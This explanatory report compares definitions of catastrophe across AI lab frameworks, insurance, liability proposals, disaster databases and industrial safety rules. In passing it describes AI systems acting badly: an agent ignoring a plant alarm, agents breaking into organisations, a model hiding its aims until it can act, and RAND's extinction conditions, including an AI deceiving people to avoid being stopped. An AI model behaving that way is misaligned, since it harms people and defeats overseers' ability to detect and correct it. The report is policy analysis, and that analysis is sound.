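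In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI starts with a severe harm, such as an outbreak that kills thousands of people, and asks who might cause it and what currently stops them. For the High threshold, it considers a terrorist with a basic technical background who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the skill. A model reaches the threshold if it would remove that obstacle by giving such a person "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Help is "counterfactual" only if it makes a difference, so a recipe that the novice could have found with a search engine doesn't count.

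OpenAI then tests the model with expert-written questions on five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some of the questions cover troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools directly, such as to order materials online. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way round refusals, and it treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

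OpenAI sets a pass mark for the automated tests in advance. A model that reaches the mark may have crossed the threshold, and the company can then commission slower studies, such as experiments where people attempt real laboratory work. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides what to do. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule that out.

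The death toll enters only at the first step. By the time someone is marking the model's answers about growing a virus, it no longer appears. The three companies' thresholds for biological weapons show how little of it survives:

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Compared with | Size of harm in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices making known agents | Tools of 2021 | None |
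| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training | Not stated | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Google, tracked level | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Significant but not severe |
| Google, critical level | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Severe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-funded teams lacking a top specialist | AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse |
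| OpenAI, Critical | Experts making new agents, or no human at all | Not stated | Comparable to the most dangerous known agents |

### How much does the number matter?

Between its 2025 and 2026 documents, OpenAI lowered its harm threshold from thousands of deaths to just over 50, but its tests for biological weapons barely changed. The two upper tiers in the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework repeat the 2025 wording of High and Critical almost exactly. The upper tiers for cyberattacks also closely follow the older text.

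This is reasonable for biology, because a test designed for the larger disaster also covers the smaller one. A novice who can grow and release a dangerous pathogen might kill 20 people or 20,000, depending on the agent, the place and how quickly doctors notice.

Guarding against a larger disaster also covers a smaller one only when both require the same ability. OpenAI tests mainly for biological capability and uses the results as its indicator for chemical weapons too, because biological weapons could do more damage. This is easy to defend if the aim is to prevent thousands of deaths, but harder if the threshold is 50, since a nerve agent in a railway station could kill that many and a model might be good at chemistry but poor at virology. The 2026 document uses the lower figure but still gives priority to biology. Cyberattacks raise the same problem, because criminals might do $1 billion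 of damage with help that falls into OpenAI's lowest tier, such as technical support for campaigns that use known methods.

The list of harm categories affects testing much more than the size of the harm threshold does. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although its definition of catastrophe would easily cover a large enough cyberattack. OpenAI doesn't track nuclear weapons, although they could kill far more people than its definition requires. Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents because European experts put it on a list. OpenAI was also adopting a lower harm threshold at the time, but that would not have brought manipulation back. Being listed wasn't enough to get manipulation tested before release, because OpenAI also had to believe that a useful test existed.

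The size of a harm affects which scenarios companies choose to worry about, but only very roughly. A company worried about something like COVID-19 will test whether a model helps with transmissible viruses, and one worried about dozens of deaths should include industrial poisons in its tests. The scenario changes when the concern grows from dozens of deaths to millions, but almost never when it grows from 50 to 100. If California lowered its threshold to 10 deaths, companies would probably run the same biology tests, so requiring a separate chemistry test would change their testing more.

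## How insurers and liability law define a catastrophe

AI companies use their definitions of catastrophe to guide testing, while insurers need a definition because they may have to pay when a catastrophe happens. For an insurer, a catastrophe is an event that leads to payouts on many policies at once. Deaths matter mainly through the claims they lead to, so a disaster that kills thousands of uninsured people may cost the industry very little.

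Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 140. If all 10,000 customers instead rely on the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for everyone, then in most years nobody claims, but about once a century the insurer owes $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs about 70 times as much in reserve in the second. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims at once.

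### Thresholds in dollars

In the United States, Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, decides which events count as catastrophes for the insurance industry. According to Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, a guide from about 2022, an event qualifies if PCS expects it to cause more than $25 million in damage and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. The number of deaths is not a criterion. Insurers use PCS's loss estimates to set aside money and send out claims adjusters.

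The threshold is much higher in some other markets. In Japan it is $2 billion, so a storm with $500 million of insured damage would be a catastrophe in Florida but not in Osaka. The threshold for cyber events is $250 million worldwide. On that basis, PCS designated the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 a cyber catastrophe (Carrier Management, 2024). A faulty security software update, not an attack, had caused Windows computers to fail widely.

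The Swiss Re Institute (2026), the research arm of a company that insures other insurers, uses broader criteria for its annual catastrophe count. For 2025, an event qualified if it caused at least $68.1 million in insured losses ($27.4 million for shipping and $54.9 million for aviation), caused $136.3 million in total economic losses, or left 20 people dead or missing, 50 injured or 2,000 homeless. The institute counted 280 such events that year. It adjusts losses for inflation, while California's SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold. But its insured losses exclude liability and life insurance. If 10,000 patients sued an AI developer and the developer's insurers paid $5 billion, none of that would count as insured losses.

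The federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, uses several thresholds in sequence. Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* sets them out:

| Step | Amount | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | More than $5 million in losses from one attack | The Treasury Secretary can certify an act of terrorism |
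| Trigger | More than $200 million in terrorism losses in a year | Federal payments become possible |
| Deductible | 20% of an insurer's premiums in the eligible lines | The insurer pays this part itself |
| Federal share | 80% of losses above the deductible | The Treasury pays |
| Cap | $100 billion | Neither the Treasury nor insurers owe anything more |

An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million. The Treasury would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million.

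The programme certifies attacks individually, then adds the losses from certified attacks together to see if they reach the trigger. Fifty attacks that each cost $4.9 million would total $245 million, which is above the trigger, but none could count because each is too small to certify. The AI laws have no equivalent of the programme's cap, and their duties apply however large the disaster.

The programme's legal authority expires at the end of 2027. The House has passed the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would extend it to 2034. The bill would also raise the certification amount to $10 million starting in 2029, according to the committee report (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Certified cyberattacks can qualify, but the statute requires that individuals commit them to coerce the public or influence the government. An AI agent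 that shut down a power grid without human direction probably would not count.

### One occurrence or several

SB 53 leaves open what counts as a single incident. Insurers have fought over that question for decades because it determines how much they owe, and their contracts contain more developed answers.

Reinsurance contracts often use an hours clause, which treats all losses from the same peril within a fixed period as one event. The period is commonly 72 hours for a windstorm and 168 hours for a flood. In the earlier example, an extortion gang's AI agent cripples 40 hospitals over six weeks, at a total cost of $1.2 billion. If the attacks were spread evenly, a 168-hour clause would divide the campaign into six events of about $200 million each. A reinsurer that covers only losses above $250 million per event would then owe nothing. Without the clause, it might owe most of the $950 million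 above that threshold.

Some contracts group losses by origin instead of time. English courts have read "arising from one event" more narrowly than "arising from one originating cause". If a flaw in a model's safeguards let twenty unconnected poisoners get expert help, their attacks would probably be twenty events, but an insurer could argue that the flaw was their one originating cause.

Small differences in policy wording can change a payout by billions of dollars. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence and argued that the two aircraft strikes were two occurrences. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence under some insurers' wording, and another found two under other insurers' wording.

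A policyholder wants two occurrences when the loss exceeds the limit for one, and one occurrence when a deductible applies to each, so insurers and policyholders can swap arguments from case to case. Under California's law, by contrast, a developer always has a reason to count harms separately. California's legislature could adopt either an hours clause or a clause about a common originating cause. An hours clause would be easy to apply but would fit slow cyber campaigns poorly, while a common-cause clause would cover the hospitals and possibly the poisoners too.

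### What insurers have excluded

Many American business policies follow standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. According to Verisk in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third removes cover for injury and damage from products and completed work.

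The exclusions have no harm threshold, so they apply to a $20,000 claim and a $20 billion claim alike if generative AI is the source. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for products and completed work, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model trained on data and able to create content or responses. This definition covers every frontier model, but probably not software that only recognises tumours in scans, however many patients it misdiagnoses.

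The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI.

Insurers have moved quickly to seek AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. CSIS cites reporting that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. Not every insurer with permission to use the exclusions will do so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to.

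Insurers give two main reasons for excluding AI. Losses could be correlated, and insurers can't see how their customers use AI, so they can't tell careful firms from careless ones or charge them different premiums. A Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusion forms told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to cover a customer at all. That is a fair argument for making an exclusion available, but a weaker one for excluding every AI-related injury, since a contractor who uses a chatbot for one cost estimate is hardly part of a global correlated loss.

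Models of correlated AI loss are at an early stage. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, looks for single points of failure that many companies share, and notes that AI can cause harm while working exactly as designed. Such harm is harder to model than an outage because there may be no moment when anything breaks. The trade association for the Lloyd's insurance market in London surveyed 144 participants in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion instead of data, according to CSIS.

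Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re's policies pay when a model performs below an agreed level, such as a maximum error rate. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, the most that CSIS found for any developer. That is less than a third of SB 53's $1 billion property damage threshold for a catastrophic incident.

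### Losses nobody can collect

Liability law is meant to make a company careful by making it pay for the harm it causes, but this works only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer has $300 million of insurance and $100 billion of assets, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that costs $2 trillion. The developer could pay for only a small part of that harm.

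- If the pandemic happens and the developer loses every lawsuit, victims collect at most $100.3 billion, about five cents for each dollar lost.
- The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer and its insurer can expect to pay only about $100 million a year.
- A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million a year would be a bargain for society and a bad investment for the developer.

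The real position would be worse, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected future profits, which could disappear the day after such a disaster. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue, and survivors of a permanent AI takeover might find no court willing or able to enforce a judgment. The developer therefore faces almost the same bill for a $200 billion disaster as for the end of civilisation, so liability law gives it no extra reason to prevent the end of civilisation.

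An insurer that has promised to pay at most $300 million loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to insist on precautions that matter only for the larger one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that tort law largely sets the limits on what insurers can do. Insurers struggle with harms that are diffuse, that appear years later, or that nobody can trace to a particular company.

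The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about defamation suits and faulty chatbots. But the new policies' limits of $25 million to $50 million are little evidence that anyone could insure a loss thousands of times larger.

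### Nuclear power's layers

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the liability of nuclear operators and spreads it in layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays a share, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer comes to about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme, and a court can require the owners to pay a further 5%.

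The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the act's two main layers of coverage at $15.5 billion. Above that, the act commits Congress only to decide whether more relief is needed. The two layers would cover about 5% of the damage from a $300 billion accident, the same fraction as in the AI example. The scheme's largest test, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, cost the insurance pools about $71 million.

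Ordinary American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but only because Price-Anderson covers them instead. No such fund covers the AI risks that insurers exclude. The nuclear scheme also gives each operator a direct stake in its competitors' safety, since all the other operators must help pay for an accident at one plant.

CSIS recommends preparing such a layered scheme for AI. It cites an industry proposal for roughly $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also uses Price-Anderson as a model, with government covering losses above the private layers. It suggests that in return governments could share summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

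The analogy has limits. There are about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and overseen by one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If six companies shared a $15 billion layer, each would owe $2.5 billion, possibly just after a disaster had frightened away their customers and investors. A cap on liability also subsidizes the risk above it. A government promise to absorb the largest losses can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful even if the government never pays, although CSIS says a backstop that never triggers "would cost nothing".

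Any such scheme would also need its own definition of an AI catastrophe. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) names the lack of an AI-specific trigger as an obstacle to catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money when a defined disaster happens. A trigger based on total industry losses would be easy to measure, but the bond might pay an insurer that had lost little or fail to pay one that had lost a lot. Vague wording can also lead to long disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over about $1.4 billion, because the insurers said the attack fell under an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in January 2024.

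### Strict liability from 100 deaths

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means that victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) counts any of the following as catastrophic if an AI model causes it:

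- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, and property damage also adds up over twelve months. The bill does not list pathways to harm. The 200 deaths caused by the twenty poisoners would therefore count if they happened within a year, as would the separate deaths of 100 patients after bad dosage advice. A cyberattack that a human directs from start to finish would count if it seriously disrupted a power grid, whatever the damage cost.

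This fits accumulative harm much better than SB 53 does, but it creates an abrupt threshold. If a developer's models cause 99 deaths in a year, each family must prove negligence or a defect in the usual way. If they cause 100, all the families can recover without proving either. A family suing over a single death would also have to show that at least 99 others occurred, and the developer may be the only party with the records. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies the bill partly on the ground that victims can't see inside the laboratories, so it is odd that the bill doesn't help them establish the number of deaths.

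The bill also does nothing to fix the collection problem. Its findings describe harms too large for any victim or downstream company to "absorb or insure against", yet it doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital. In the pandemic example, strict liability would make it easier for victims to win but would not increase the $100.3 billion they could collect. Strict liability would mainly affect disasters of perhaps $1 billion to $100 billion, where negligence is hard to prove and the developer can still pay.

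An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses a similar threshold to limit liability rather than impose it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. It could therefore protect a negligent developer after a disaster that killed 100 people, even though the previous bill could make a developer liable for the same disaster without fault.

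Ramakrishnan (2026) objects that liability after the fact is not only inadequate for frontier AI but "in certain respects perverse", because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. An engineer's memo warning of a danger can become evidence against the company, which is a reason not to write it. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts must check the companies' work beforehand. The worry about memos is strongest under negligence, where the case depends on what the company knew, and weaker under strict liability, where the company pays either way.

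### Punitive damages for a disaster that hasn't happened

In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should make developers pay in advance for the risk of harms for which no court could collect damages afterwards. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, without requiring proof of malice or recklessness. Weil also favours strict liability and compulsory insurance.

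The developer with the 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a $2 trillion pandemic faces expected costs about $1.9 billion a year lower than the harm it risks. Suppose the same weakness in its safeguards also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a smaller accident, in which a novice using the model sickens a few hundred people and does $200 million in damage. If a court added $19 billion to the award for that accident, the developer's expected costs would rise to the full $2 billion, because a tenth of $19 billion is $1.9 billion. The developer could pay for this accident, which it could not do for the pandemic.

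In principle, a court using this method could count lost lives and even lost futures, along with any other harm it was willing to price. But someone would have to estimate the probability of the pandemic. If it were 1 in 100,000, the same reasoning would give an award of $190 million, and no jury has a reliable way to choose between the two figures. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award here is 95 times the compensation. Weil's supporters can reply that the limit was designed for punishing past conduct, not for pricing a continuing risk, but they would have to persuade the Court.

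The proposal also works only if a small accident comes first. A model that helps with weapons may well cause minor harm before major harm, but if a model hides its aims until it can act on them, courts may have no earlier case to hear.

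## How disaster agencies and safety regulators measure catastrophe

To make a developer pay in advance for the risk of a pandemic, a court would need to know how likely the pandemic was. Engineers and safety regulators have estimated the likelihood of accidents at chemical plants and nuclear reactors since the 1970s. Disaster agencies mostly count the dead and ask whether local people can cope. These bodies' thresholds range from ten deaths to hundreds of millions, and California's threshold of 50 is near the bottom.

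### EM-DAT: ten deaths, or 100 people affected

The best-known international disaster database, EM-DAT, began in 1988 at the University of Louvain in Belgium. Its *General Definitions and Concepts* defines a disaster as an event that "overwhelms local capacity", so that people need outside help. Nobody can measure that directly in thousands of old records, so the database uses proxies. EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* include an event if it leaves at least ten people dead or missing, affects at least 100, or leads to a declared emergency or a call for international assistance. A flood that drowns three people and leaves 150 homeless therefore qualifies.

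The threshold is low because of what the database is for. Delforge and other researchers on the project write that its founders, who worked with the World Health Organization, meant it mainly for officials preparing for disasters. An official choosing between flood warnings and stronger school buildings needs to know about the many small floods as well as the rare large earthquake. A disaster that kills ten people can also overwhelm a fishing village with one clinic, though a large city would cope. A researcher who cares only about disasters with more than 1,000 deaths can filter out the rest, but can't recover events nobody recorded. Recording an event imposes no duty on anyone, so including too many does little harm.

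EM-DAT covers technological disasters only if they are accidents, so it would leave out the nerve agent attack on the railway station, which SB 53 would count. EM-DAT would include the 60 deaths near the chemical plant whose AI agent ignored an alarm, but SB 53 probably would not, even though 60 deaths is enough for both.

### "Extraordinary" casualties in American emergency law

Congress defined "catastrophic incident" in emergency law in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. The version in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 701* (2024) sets no numerical threshold. It covers any natural disaster, act of terrorism or other man-made disaster that causes "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage", or disruption that severely affects the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale or government functions in an area.

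The federal government normally sends disaster help after a state governor asks for it. Under a 2008 annex to the national response plan, once the Secretary of Homeland Security designates an incident as catastrophic, federal agencies start moving medical teams, search crews and supplies towards the area without waiting for a request. Most of the federal money still depends on a separate declaration by the President.

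The Secretary did not invoke an earlier version of the annex when Katrina struck in 2005, and a House inquiry later criticised him for that. A fixed death threshold would not have helped, because nobody knew the toll while New Orleans was flooding. If the rule had required 1,000 confirmed deaths, the supplies might have left weeks late. A vague term lets an official act on what is probably happening, but the response then depends on that official's willingness to use it.

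The definition also covers disasters with few casualties. A cyberattack that stopped hospitals, phones and card payments across three states could qualify even if fewer than 50 people died. A bloodless handover of government to AI systems might also fit, since the definition lists government functions, but disaster relief such as search crews and bottled water would do little to help.

### Britain's register, where 60 deaths are "moderate"

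The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the latest public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, according to the government's accompanying guide, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once they have discarded highly unlikely extremes. They score how likely the scenario is and rate its impact from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations.

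The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) gives example figures for deaths, casualties and cost, which the 2025 edition repeats.

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
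| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

On this scale the attack on the railway station is a moderate event, and so is a loss of $1 billion, which is less than £1 billion. Both of California's thresholds for catastrophe therefore fall in the middle band of the British scale. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would exceed California's casualty threshold, but it would count as "limited" on the British scale unless it rated higher on another dimension.

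The other dimensions can change a score greatly. The 2025 edition rated a failure of the drinking water supply as minor. The 2026 edition raised the rating to catastrophic because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services than officials expected. A rule based only on deaths and property damage would not have changed the rating unless the new analysis also predicted more deaths. The move from the lowest rating to the highest in one year also shows how uncertain these scores can be.

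The likelihood scale runs from less than 0.2% to more than 25%, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks. Officials give a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance within five years, or roughly once every 18 to 100 years. They can't use past frequencies in the same way for a terrorist attack, so they estimate a percentage from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

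Unlike SB 53, the register gives a probability for every harm. But it is a planning tool, and no combination of scores makes a risk unacceptable or obliges anyone to stop what they are doing. It also leaves out the most extreme outcomes, because officials discard highly unlikely versions of each risk before scoring it.

### Why AI has no score

The 2026 register gives impact and likelihood scores to "acute" risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. AI has no score of its own because the guide lists it, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life.

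The UK government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, because it thinks scoring probability and impact works less well for systemic, lasting problems. The document describes 26 risks in prose. Its AI section mentions biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, cyberattacks and the possible use of frontier AI to design a biological weapon. This approach can cover harm that builds up over time, which SB 53 excludes, but readers can't tell whether officials consider AI a bigger danger than plant pests, which are also on the list.

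AI affects the scored risks indirectly. According to the guide, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and departments must show how chronic risks like AI worsen acute events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition adds a scenario of a cyberattack on data centres, with a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact. Some of that likelihood presumably reflects AI, but the score doesn't show how much.

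In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of the risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The July edition kept AI in the chronic category. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to "major incidents involving agentic AI" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)).

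The National Risk Register prescribes an emergency team for acute risks. AI agents broke into several outside organisations this year, and each break-in was a separate, dated event. The gradual effects of AI still belong in the chronic analysis, but a loss-of-control incident now looks much more like an acute risk, such as a reservoir collapse, than a chronic one, such as antimicrobial resistance. It could have its own scenario and scores. Officials have already scored one harm that needn't kill anyone, interference in the democratic process, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced its addition.

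### Fifty deaths, once in 5,000 years

Industrial safety regulators face a problem much closer to that of AI legislators. A private company runs something useful that might kill many people who have no say in running it, and the regulator has to decide how much of that risk to allow.

Engineers often describe the risk with an F-N curve. N is a number of deaths, and F is how often per year accidents kill N *or more* people. Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

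- a pipe leak that kills 3 people, expected once in 100 years;
- a fire that kills 60, expected once in 10,000 years;
- a gas release that kills 200, expected once in 20,000 years.

An engineer adds the frequencies of the fire and the gas release to find how often accidents kill at least 50 people. The total is 0.00015 a year, or about once in 6,700 years. Only the gas release kills at least 100 people, so accidents that deadly happen once in 20,000 years. Plotting F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N gives a curve that falls from left to right. The scales are usually logarithmic so that small and large accidents fit on one page.

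In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set a limit for such risks in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The example plant passes. If the company added a storage tank that might fail once in 10,000 years and kill 80 people, the frequency of accidents with at least 50 deaths would rise to 0.00025 per year, or once in 4,000 years, and the plant would fail. The company can't avoid failing by assessing each accident separately, because the curve adds up their frequencies.

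Unlike California's figure, HSE's has a published origin. It comes from studies of Canvey Island on the Thames, where more than 30,000 people lived near refineries and gas storage, and it reflects the level of risk society had been prepared to tolerate there. Past tolerance is a weaker justification than an argument for what people should tolerate, but it gives critics something to dispute.

HSE's criterion is one point on the graph. Analysts often extend it into a line by requiring accidents ten times as deadly to be ten times as rare, so 500 deaths would be intolerable more often than once in 50,000 years. Dutch guidance for dangerous sites is stricter about large accidents. Its line starts at 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, and accidents ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. Under the first line, one disaster that kills 500 people counts about as much as ten that kill 50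 each, but under the Dutch line it counts for much more.

An operator whose plant passes HSE's test must still reduce the risk if it falls in a middle region below the limit. The risk there must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must adopt any precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *HID's Approach to 'As Low As Reasonably Practicable' (ALARP) Decisions* (2025) tells inspectors to apply this approach when judging a site's safety case. The possibility of many deaths at once also affects how much an operator should spend, according to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*.

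The limit is less strict in practice than it looks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, states that current policy is not to force operators to reduce risks that are a concern only because many people could die at once. Inspectors can still act on the risk to each individual neighbour. Companies also use HSE's criteria to set their own targets. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice.

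### California's fifty has no frequency

SB 53 sets nearly the same death threshold as HSE's criterion, probably by coincidence, and both apply to a single event. The important difference is that HSE also specifies a frequency. For example, three AI models might each give expert-level help with a chemical attack that kills 60 people.

| Model | Chance of the attack each year | Expected deaths per year | HSE's limit | SB 53's casualty threshold |
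|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 20 | 3 | Exceeded 250 times over | Met |
| B | 1 in 4,000 | 0.015 | Slightly exceeded | Met |
| C | 1 in 10 million | 0.000006 | Far below | Met |

Model A is 500,000 times as dangerous as model C, but the casualty threshold does not distinguish between them. The phrase "foreseeable and material" may exclude model C, but the statute does not distinguish A from B. A company could describe the catastrophic risk from either A or B as acceptable under a framework it wrote itself.

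This is tolerable in a law about disclosure, because readers could apply their own frequency if the companies published their estimates. It is a bigger problem for the federal FRONTIER Act, whose test of "acceptable" safeguards would let a developer refuse the cheap filter that halves the risk of a pandemic. Under HSE's approach, the developer would have to install the filter because its cost would not be grossly disproportionate to the lives it would be expected to save.

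Legislators couldn't just copy HSE's figure into an AI law. Engineers know roughly how often valves and tanks fail because there are millions of them, but nobody has comparable records of novices attempting nerve agent attacks with an AI model's help. The method British officials use for terrorism, which weighs intent, capability and vulnerability, would give a rough estimate at best. That could still be enough to fail model A. If experts put its risk anywhere between 1 in 5 and 1 in 500, the whole range would be above the limit. Only models near the limit, such as model B, would need a more precise estimate.

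Drafters would also have to decide what the frequency applies to. HSE's limit applies to a single site or complex. If Britain had a thousand sites exactly at the limit, it could expect an accident with at least 50 deaths every five years. Twenty frontier models at the same limit would together be expected to cause one every 250 years, and the people at risk would live all over the world instead of beside a factory. A limit for each model would allow more total risk as companies released more models, so a limit for each developer, or for the whole industry, would make more sense.

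### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

HSE's scale has no category for a disaster that affects most of the world. Congress addressed disasters of that size in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

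Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, though extinction hardly needs one. The Act's definition of existential risk is narrower than the one most philosophers use, which also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects even if some people survive. A permanent handover of control to AI systems that killed no one would not be an existential risk under the Act, although it might well be a global catastrophic risk, because it could set civilisation back.

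Congress wrote the definitions to support a risk assessment and a response strategy. The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks over the next 30 years, estimating likelihood and consequences separately where feasible, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. It also called for a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident. The Act's definition of that term, in the U.S. Code's *§ 821. Definitions*, resembles the one from 2006. The basic needs it lists are food, water, shelter, communication, sanitation and health services, and public safety, all of which people need whether the cause is a volcano or an engineered virus.

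The assessment, which the research organisation RAND published in October 2024, covered six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, largely because of hazards that people create or influence.

RAND treated AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but allowed that it could also create new ones. Scientists can estimate from craters that an asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years. There is no such record for AI, and RAND did not estimate a comparable frequency for an AI catastrophe. So for AI, officials provided a size but no comparable probability under the one American law that required both.

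In May 2025 RAND researchers published a separate report on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate warming of the climate. They couldn't describe a scenario in which extinction was certain, but couldn't rule extinction out either. They thought it would take an AI system that aimed at extinction, controlled key physical systems, deceived people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and could keep running without human maintenance. A developer could test for these conditions, at least in part, which nobody can do for a setback to civilisation.

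The 2022 Act seems to have had little influence on AI legislation since. The FRONTIER Act uses California's formula instead of the existing federal definition of global catastrophic risk. That was probably the right choice for a regulatory trigger, because a company could argue for years about whether a cyberattack would "set back human civilization". The next assessment isn't due until the 2030s, an interval that is reasonable for volcanoes but long for AI.

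### Ten million deaths or a tenth of humanity

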